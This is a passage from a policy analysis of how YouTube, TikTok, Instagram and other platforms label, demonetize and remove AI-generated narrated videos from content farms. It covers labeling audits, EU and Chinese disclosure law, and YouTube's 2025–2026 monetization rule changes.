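Instagram appeared to improve sharply, but the September test used different tools and so few files that a single file changed Instagram's result by six percentage points.

In March, a file's metadata partly determined whether platforms labeled it. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta's tool used a different kind of metadata, which Instagram could read.

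Even standard metadata doesn't guarantee a label. In September, 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, yet YouTube did not label a video from OpenAI's Sora 2 that had valid C2PA metadata. It did label a video from the company Luma that had only a visible watermark, which suggests that YouTube's new detection software identified the video from its images.

The September researchers also downloaded their posts where possible and re-examined the files. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, although Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognize each company's own AI content. Only TikTok consistently recorded its own label in the file. An AI video downloaded from one platform and reposted on another will therefore often lack the information the second platform needs to label it.

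### Labels on videos already in circulation

Test uploads show how platforms handle files straight from a generator. Operators may edit their files or remove the metadata before uploading, so researchers also need to check videos that viewers come across.

Stanusch and colleagues collected TikTok search results twice in June 2025, ten days apart, and found labels on 42 percent of the AI content in the first collection and 59 percent in the second. AI Forensics reports a labeling rate of 23 percent on Instagram, but that is only three of 13 posts.

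*Drowning in AI Slop* examined 10,722 posts collected in late August 2026 using keywords such as "war", "trump" and "deepfake". Disclosure labels appeared on 34 percent of the Instagram posts, 21 percent of those on TikTok, 12 percent on YouTube and 5 percent on X. These percentages don't show how much AI content went unlabeled on each platform, because nobody knows how many of the posts were AI-made.

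Experts examined 500 of the posts by eye for deepfakes, meaning generated or altered content that a viewer could take for real. They found 43 in the posts collected with keywords on politics, security and similar subjects, and the platforms had labeled 14 of them, or 33 percent. If those 43 were a random sample, the margin of error would put the labeling rate between about 20 and 48 percent. The deepfakes in the whole set of 500 had a median of 160,000 views, so unlabeled ones can reach a large audience.

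Automatic labeling has grown. Creators applied 37 percent of the TikTok labels in the 2026 collection, down from nearly all a year earlier. On YouTube, labels were much more common on videos uploaded after June 2026, shortly after the new detection system arrived, though more people may also have been posting AI videos.

Official records don't fill the gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but the database has no filter for labels. Of the four platforms, only Instagram's entries allow a useful breakdown for synthetic media, and almost all of them are removals or reductions in reach.

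### No tests of narration

None of these audits tested synthetic narration. Indicator uploaded images and videos to test whether platforms recognized AI-generated visuals, and Stanusch and colleagues looked for AI imagery. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, experts could look more closely at a post if the voice was suspicious, but they couldn't classify it as AI-generated by sound alone. The study also excluded YouTube's notices about synthetic audio. The Roman concrete video with stock footage would have counted as human-made in every audit.

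Researchers could easily test how platforms label AI narration. They could add different soundtracks to the same stock footage, including a human reading, stock voices from several services, and a clone of a volunteer's voice. They would upload each version to every platform twice, once declaring AI use and once not. The undeclared human version would show whether platforms mistakenly label human narration as AI, and the declared versions would show where viewers see the label.

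### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires companies that provide speech generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make available a way to detect the mark. An amendment that entered into force on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) gave companies until December 2 to comply for generators already on the market before August 2 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

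Much code-drawn video may not need to be marked as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude source code from the marking rule, as well as rendered frames that come from simple data processing. If a language model writes a program and ordinary software draws the pictures, the synthetic voice may be the only part that needs a mark. However, the guidelines cover video that AI agents produce for people to watch, so the film might need a mark if an agent both writes the program and renders the film.

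People who publish AI content professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, and the EU did not postpone it. It can apply to operators outside the EU who post on the open internet. Platforms that only host other people's videos don't have this duty, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks.

It is unclear whether a stock narrator counts as a deepfake. A deepfake must resemble an existing person, object, place or event and falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include people who could plausibly exist, and it counts a voice as a personal characteristic, so a humanlike narrator whom viewers take for a real person could qualify. But the Commission's examples exclude AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks and animation if nobody is deceived about who is narrating. The guidelines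 aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Clones of real people are more clearly covered. The guidelines' examples include both audio that clones a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and a synthetic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating employees, so permission doesn't seem to remove the duty to disclose. A maker who clones their own voice could follow YouTube's rules without disclosing it and still have to tell viewers under EU law.

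The notice must be easy to spot without special tools or extra clicks, so a label hidden in YouTube's expanded description probably wouldn't be enough. Viewers must get the notice by the time they first see or hear the deepfake. Deepfakes made before August 2, 2026 don't need labels, which exempts a farm's older videos.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A farm with €100,000 in yearly revenue could therefore be fined at most €3,000, about eleven days of revenue.

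### What Chinese law requires

China's broader rules, the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, took effect on September 1, 2025. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on any kind of AI-generated content in public online spaces. A stock AI narrator over real footage therefore needs a label even if nobody could mistake the voice for a particular person's.

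The measures require synthetic speech to include a spoken notice or a recognizable sound signal at the beginning, end or a suitable point in between. The service that generates the speech must also record its origin in the file's metadata. People who upload AI content must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and warn viewers.

These labels can easily disappear when a video leaves China. Operators who renarrate Douyin clips for TikTok remove any spoken notice along with the original soundtrack.

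## Loss of ad income and removal of channels

A disclosure label doesn't reduce a channel's share of ad income. YouTube can go further by demonetizing the channel, which excludes it from the Partner Program but leaves its videos online, or by removing it. The monetization rules forbid much more than the posting rules, so a farm can lose its ad income without breaking any posting rule.

### How the pay rules changed

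YouTube had long refused to pay for what it called "repetitious content". On July 15, 2025, it renamed the category "inauthentic content" and made clear that this included mass-produced videos. The announcement confused many creators, and a YouTube community manager quoted by PPC Land called the change "a minor update to our longstanding guideline". In its log of policy changes, YouTube says the aim was to "better identify" such content. Better identification could lead to more demonetizations even if the rule stayed the same.

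In July 2026, YouTube divided its "inauthentic content" category into three: generic or repetitive content, unsatisfying or off-putting content, and AI personas on sensitive topics. The changes took effect on July 16, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). YouTube denied that it had tightened its rules, and a spokesperson told Tubefilter, "This is not a new policy." Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said the same in a video interview and explained that creators had not found the term "inauthentic content" very useful (Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content Barred From Monetization*).

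The versions of YouTube's policy page from June and August 2026 differ in several ways:

| Subject | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What each video needs | Substance that varies from video to video | Varied substance, plus creative, educational or other value |
| Reassurance for creators | Pay is fine if the average viewer can clearly tell the videos apart | Sentence removed |
| Sign of a template | Easy to repeat at scale | May feel repetitive after several videos in a row |
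| Reading out other people's text | Barred as inauthentic content | Barred as reused content |
| Shock and emotional manipulation | Only in the rules for children's videos | Barred on all channels |
| AI-generated experts | Not mentioned | Barred on health, law, finance and politics |

YouTube's statement is fairly accurate about templates. Both versions of the policy use almost the same words to bar AI videos that use generic templates and add none of the creator's own insight. But it was once enough for a creator to make each video clearly different, and now each one must also have some value.

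The statement is harder to accept for channels with AI-generated experts. On the June page, YouTube did say that creators in the program should be who they claim to be, but it tied this to faked engagement and financial abuse. Someone running a channel with an AI financial adviser and a different subject every week could have read the whole page without learning that the channel was ineligible. The published rules clearly changed, but enforcement may not have, because YouTube's unpublished instructions may already have required reviewers to reject such channels.

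### The rules applied to three narrated channels

404 Media describes AI-generated history videos for people to fall asleep to, most of them more than three hours long, with titles such as "Unusual Medieval Cures for Common Illnesses". A hypothetical channel has 90 of these, all with the same synthetic voice, slow zooms over generated pictures and a script that follows one outline. Under the June text, the operator could point out that medieval medicine and the American frontier are different subjects. Under the August text, a reviewer can ask whether several videos in a row feel repetitive, and these probably would. But people who want to fall asleep may like the repetition, and each script contains some history. The reviewer has to decide whether the history gives the videos enough educational value.

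YouTube's pay rules don't list synthetic narration as a fault, and they allow pay for videos that use AI to edit a script or generate a background for a well-researched story. The checked version of the Roman concrete video, a researched explainer with a synthetic voice, should therefore qualify. It might still be judged generic, because Halprin said that tutorials can count as generic if they reproduce material already common on the platform, and there may be plenty of videos on Roman concrete. A reviewer, particularly one who doesn't know the subject, may also be unable to tell a script based on a week of reading from one that a chatbot wrote in a minute. Showing sources on screen might help, although a content farm can show invented ones.

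Under the August text, a video in which a synthetic doctor recommends remedies can't earn ad income, even if all the advice is correct. This is the clearest of the three cases, but the rule covers content that "presents itself as a human expert", and some health channels don't do that. The Senior Secrets video that cited an invented Copenhagen study had cartoons and a narrator but apparently no doctor on screen. A reviewer could instead apply the rule against deceptive narratives, but would first have to find out that the study doesn't exist. The text also leaves unclear whether a real doctor can earn ad income from genuine advice presented through an AI avatar.

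Politics is also a difficult case. The written rule covers it, although press accounts of Halprin's interview mention only finance, law and health. An AI news anchor that reads out an invented report of a missile strike may not be giving advice. The rule against misleading imagery fits better, since YouTube's examples include realistic pictures of a natural disaster that never happened.

Reviewers don't watch every video on a channel. They may concentrate on its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, those with the most watch time, and its titles, thumbnails and description. An operator could therefore take more care with the few videos a reviewer is likely to open. Software also checks channels before and after they join the program, according to YouTube's *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained*.

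### Losing pay and losing the channel

| | Demonetization | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Rules behind it | Partner Program policies | Community Guidelines, including the spam policy |
| Videos | Stay online | Disappear |
| Ads | YouTube can still show them and keep the revenue | None |
| Other income | Sponsors and outside affiliate links remain possible | Ends on YouTube |
| Starting again | The owner can reapply later | The owner may not use or open any other channel |

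A demonetized creator has 21 days to appeal. Since 2023, creators have been able to reapply 30 days after a first rejection and 90 days after a further one. In July 2024, YouTube began giving some channels seven days' warning before demonetization, so they could appeal while still earning. According to Net Influencer, Halprin mentioned only the 21-day and 90-day periods in 2026. He also said that how often viewers or software flag a video does not affect the channel's eligibility.

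YouTube can also withhold earnings linked to a violation or deduct them from money it hasn't paid out, and an investigation can delay payment for up to 90 days. For an operator who has already paid for scripts and editing, losing or waiting for this money may hurt more than losing future income.

YouTube's rules on ad income and channel removal now overlap more than they did. In May 2026, its *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* defined video spam as excessive, repetitive or untargeted posting that also did something else, such as luring viewers to another site with a false promise. A history farm that kept its audience on YouTube did not fit that definition well. By August, when YouTube removed New York Reports and similar channels, its spam policy banned using automation to mass-produce repetitive videos with minimal changes. A templated channel can now break both sets of rules,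 and YouTube does not explain in either policy when it will stop the payments and when it will remove the channel.

YouTube can also remove videos for false claims, but only on certain subjects. Since September 2023, it has removed videos that promote harmful or ineffective cancer treatments and given the channel a strike. In January 2025, it announced stricter enforcement, starting in India, against titles and thumbnails that promise something the video doesn't deliver, especially about news and politics. These rules don't cover errors such as a wrong date in a history video.

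### The 16 channels in Kapwing's follow-up

In January 2026, Kapwing checked the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels from its earlier study and found that 16 had disappeared or were empty. Net Influencer reports that 11 were gone and the other five had no videos. Together, the 16 had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Two of them, Cuentos Facinantes and Imperio de Jesus, accounted for about a third of the subscribers.

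YouTube said it had removed 11 of the 16 channels under its spam rules and suspended one from the Partner Program, and that the owners of the others had renamed them, made them private or deleted them, according to Roth (2026), in *YouTube’s top AI slop channels are disappearing*. YouTube therefore acted against at most 12 of the 16. Several reports nevertheless describe all 16 as terminated. The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* says that YouTube terminated them under its inauthentic content policy, but that policy governed pay, so it wouldn't normally be the reason for deleting a channel.

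Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) counts "at least 18" channels, two more than Kapwing's total of 16. The two largest channels may have been counted twice. A passage from The Verge, quoted in Boing Boing's *YouTube cracks down on AI slop* (2026), names those two and then refers to "16 other" channels, but Kapwing's total already includes them.

The 16 channels had about 16 percent of the subscribers in Kapwing's original list of 278 channels, but only 7.5 percent of the views. Kapwing estimated their income at $9.8 million a year, again using Social Blade's assumed rate rather than payment records. Tubefilter still found several other slop channels, including Riki TV and Rbrain Project, in its latest ranking of the world's 50 most-watched channels.

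Nobody appears to have published a similar check of Kapwing's list later in the year. One of the two Google abstracts gives the larger figure of 130,000 terminated channels but doesn't include their names, so outsiders can't identify the channels or tell whether any have come back.

### Whether operators come back

YouTube bars people whose channel it has terminated from using or creating another one, a rule it restated in April 2023. If they do, YouTube can terminate that channel too and reclaim its unpaid revenue. To enforce this, YouTube has to recognize the same person behind a new name, and perhaps behind a new bank account or a relative's identity.

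The evidence that operators return comes from individual cases. DFRLab saw new war-news channels with the same features appear as others vanished. If Caleb Chan's own claims are true, he lost nearly all his channels in January 2026 and had rebuilt to more than 106 by April. TNW reports that he later claimed to have more than 500 "ghost creators".

Other channels make small changes to try to regain their ad income. In 2025, YouTube stopped ad payments to two channels that published AI-made film trailers. One of them, KH Studio, then changed some descriptions from "first trailers" to "concept trailers". Tubefilter pointed out that film studios could claim the ad revenue again if the channels returned, which would give the studios a reason to tolerate them.

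Whether returning is worthwhile depends on how long a channel survives. Suppose an operator spends $1,500 before a channel qualifies for payment, and the channel then clears $500 a month. If YouTube removes such channels with probability q each month and withholds the final month's income, then

expected profit = $500 × (1 ÷ q − 1) − $1,500

The operator breaks even when q is 25 percent. If YouTube paid for the final month, the figure would be 33 percent, so withholding that payment makes each removal more effective. Doubling the start-up cost to $3,000 lowers the break-even risk to 14 percent. The higher entry requirements that start in February 2027 could therefore discourage farms even if YouTube doesn't remove channels more often.

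Kapwing's follow-up gives a rough idea of the risk in late 2025. Losing 11 to 16 of 100 channels in about three months corresponds to 4 to 6 percent a month. At 5 percent a month, the operator in the example can expect a profit of $8,000. Kapwing's channels were unusually prominent and the costs are assumed, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary farms. But occasional removals of famous channels probably won't deter many people.

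Researchers could measure how many operators return after a removal by saving the scripts and voices of a set of channels and, once some are removed, searching new channels for close matches. YouTube could measure this more accurately with its login and payment records.

### Human creators who never show their faces

Some makers of faceless videos say YouTube is punishing them for looking like content farms. According to The Next Web, YouTube adjusted its recommendations to favor people on camera, which hurts creators who research, write and narrate their own videos. The article cites The Hollywood Reporter's finding that some have hired cheap presenters through the freelance sites Fiverr and Upwork. Doctor NOS, a creator with 1.7 million subscribers, told The Hollywood Reporter that most people who make similar faceless videos "are getting demonetised".

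This is evidence that creators are worried and that some have changed how they work, but it doesn't establish that YouTube favors videos that show faces. The Next Web gives no measurements of recommendations and no statement from YouTube confirming the change. Doctor NOS was describing other people's channels, some of which may have been templated. Faceless channels could also be losing viewers because AI has brought them many new competitors. The complaint also combines lost recommendations with lost pay, which are separate decisions with different causes.

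The pay rules support a narrow version of the complaint. YouTube's list of acceptable reused content includes videos that mainly feature the uploader, and material from elsewhere if the creator is visible or explains what they added. A faceless creator who uses archive footage can qualify only by explaining what they added. A voice-over that explains the footage should be enough, but a reviewer who thinks the voice is synthetic may find it less convincing as proof of the creator's work.

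Concern about varied videos being judged repetitive goes back to 2025. A creator named Santora, whose videos each tell the story of a different animal, told Digiday that the renamed policy was "a real risk", although it had not yet affected his channels. The 2026 text is better for him in that it explicitly permits a series in which each episode has its own story, but worse in that it lists repetitive scenes of animals in exaggerated distress as ineligible.

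YouTube judges a channel as a whole, so a mistake can cost the channel all its ad income. The Next Web says that a pattern in the last 30 uploads can end payment for every video, including old ones that nobody objects to. YouTube's reply, in effect, is that it looks at originality, not at the tools or the presenter. Halprin said the rules apply equally to videos made with AI, with other computer graphics or with neither. Creators can appeal, but YouTube doesn't publish how many appeals these rules lead to or how many succeed, so it is hard to judge how well it tells original channels from unoriginal ones.

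Researchers could test the complaint by recruiting human-made channels with and without an on-camera presenter, matched by subject and size, and asking the owners to report any loss of income. If 5 percent of the channels with a presenter and 10 percent of those without one lost their income over a year, the study would need about 430 channels in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would have to recruit the owners before the year begins, because people who have just lost their income are more likely to volunteer.

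### Asking viewers about slop

In March 2026, YouTube began testing a pop-up survey in its mobile app that asks viewers how much the video they are watching resembles AI slop, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The Next Web objects that people are bad at recognizing AI content. It also notes that YouTube hasn't explained how it will weight the answers or whether poor ratings could lose a channel its income.

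A survey can be useful even when individual listeners judge poorly, because many weak judgments can add up to a good one. In the listening game run by Müller and Choong, players judged 61 percent of recordings from commercial speech services to be synthetic, but also 36 percent of human ones. If two videos drew answers at those rates, 100 ratings each would normally be enough to tell them apart. Voice clones are much harder to distinguish from real voices. Lavan's listeners judged 42 percent of clones and 38 percent of real voices to be synthetic, and separating rates that close would take about 2,350 ratings per video.

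Collecting more ratings removes random errors but not errors that most raters share. If most people think a human narrator sounds like a machine, perhaps because he speaks evenly and has an expensive microphone, even a million ratings won't correct the mistake. Faceless creators would be the most likely to be misjudged this way, since viewers can't see them speak.

The question also combines two judgments, whether a video seems AI-made and whether it is worth watching. A viewer may give the same middling score to a polished video that is obviously AI-made and a dull one made by a person. YouTube could learn more by asking the two questions separately, though neither would test whether a video is accurate, such as whether the chemistry in a video on Roman concrete is right.

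Some creators worry that Google could use the ratings to train its video models to make slop that people don't recognize, as a widely shared post on X argued. The Next Web reports that YouTube hasn't responded to this theory, and the only evidence for it is that such data could be useful for training.

### YouTube's own AI tools

YouTube limits AI slop while encouraging people to make videos with AI. Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) describes a January letter in which CEO Neal Mohan promised to do both. More than a million channels used YouTube's AI tools in December 2025, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). YouTube has since added Google's Gemini Omni model to Shorts remix and the YouTube Create app.

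YouTube argues that AI makes creative work easier and opens it to more people. On its *AI* page, the company describes new forms of creativity and less everyday work for creators. In remarks that Kapwing quotes, Mohan compared AI's effect on video to the synthesizer's effect on music and said that the percentage of AI in a video doesn't make it better or worse. Halprin told creators that the same tool can produce a large number of good videos or a large amount of "content farming", and that YouTube wants to pay only for the good videos.

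YouTube is also a major supplier of synthetic narration. PYMNTS's *YouTube Expands AI’s Role in the Creator Economy* reports that in December 2025, more than six million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video, which adds up to at least a million hours a day. If YouTube treated a synthetic voice as a sign of slop, it would likely penalize creators who use its own dubbing.

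YouTube has financial reasons both to tolerate content farms and to remove them. It keeps 45 percent of the ad revenue from a farm's long videos, and can keep all of it if it demonetizes the channel but still shows ads there. However, Tubefilter reports that advertisers threatened in 2025 to withdraw money unless YouTube cleaned up the platform. Digiday found marketers less concerned that year, and said their interest in faceless creators was growing. A platform that relied on the same advertisers for years would have reason to care about quality even if slop made money in the short term.

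YouTube wouldn't reduce supply much by withdrawing its own tools, since operators have many others. The Next Web reports that one company, Higgsfield AI, generates 4.5 million videos a day. Videos made with YouTube's tools also carry permanent labels, which makes them easier to identify than most. YouTube hasn't published how many of the channels it demonetizes had used its tools, which would be a better test of its position.

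YouTube has a stricter rule for music. *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company began excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the payments it makes out of music subscriptions. YouTube's reason was that subscribers' money "should benefit the people who make the music". The rule depends on how a track was made, not on whether it is repetitive, so YouTube could exclude even an original and popular song. Hutchinson expects disputes over which tracks count as fully AI-generated. The announcement concerns subscription money, so it does not affect ad income from narrated videos.

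### Pay rules at Meta and TikTok

Meta's main rule on pay concerns copying. In July 2025, it announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text without meaningful changes would temporarily lose access to its payment programs, and that Facebook would show everything they post to fewer people. Meta said that stitching clips together or adding a watermark doesn't count as a meaningful change. The rule wouldn't stop a farm that generates its own scripts, narration and pictures, because those videos aren't copies.

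TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for original videos longer than one minute and takes originality, watch time, search value and engagement into account. The minimum length excludes many short visual jokes but suits narrated stories and explainers.

Operators who put AI narration over clips from Douyin should fail all three platforms' originality rules if they only translate the original narration. New commentary is harder to judge because YouTube accepts edited footage from other creators if the uploader adds a storyline and commentary, and a language model can write both in a few seconds. A reviewer who has never seen the Douyin video may also not realize that the footage came from somebody else.
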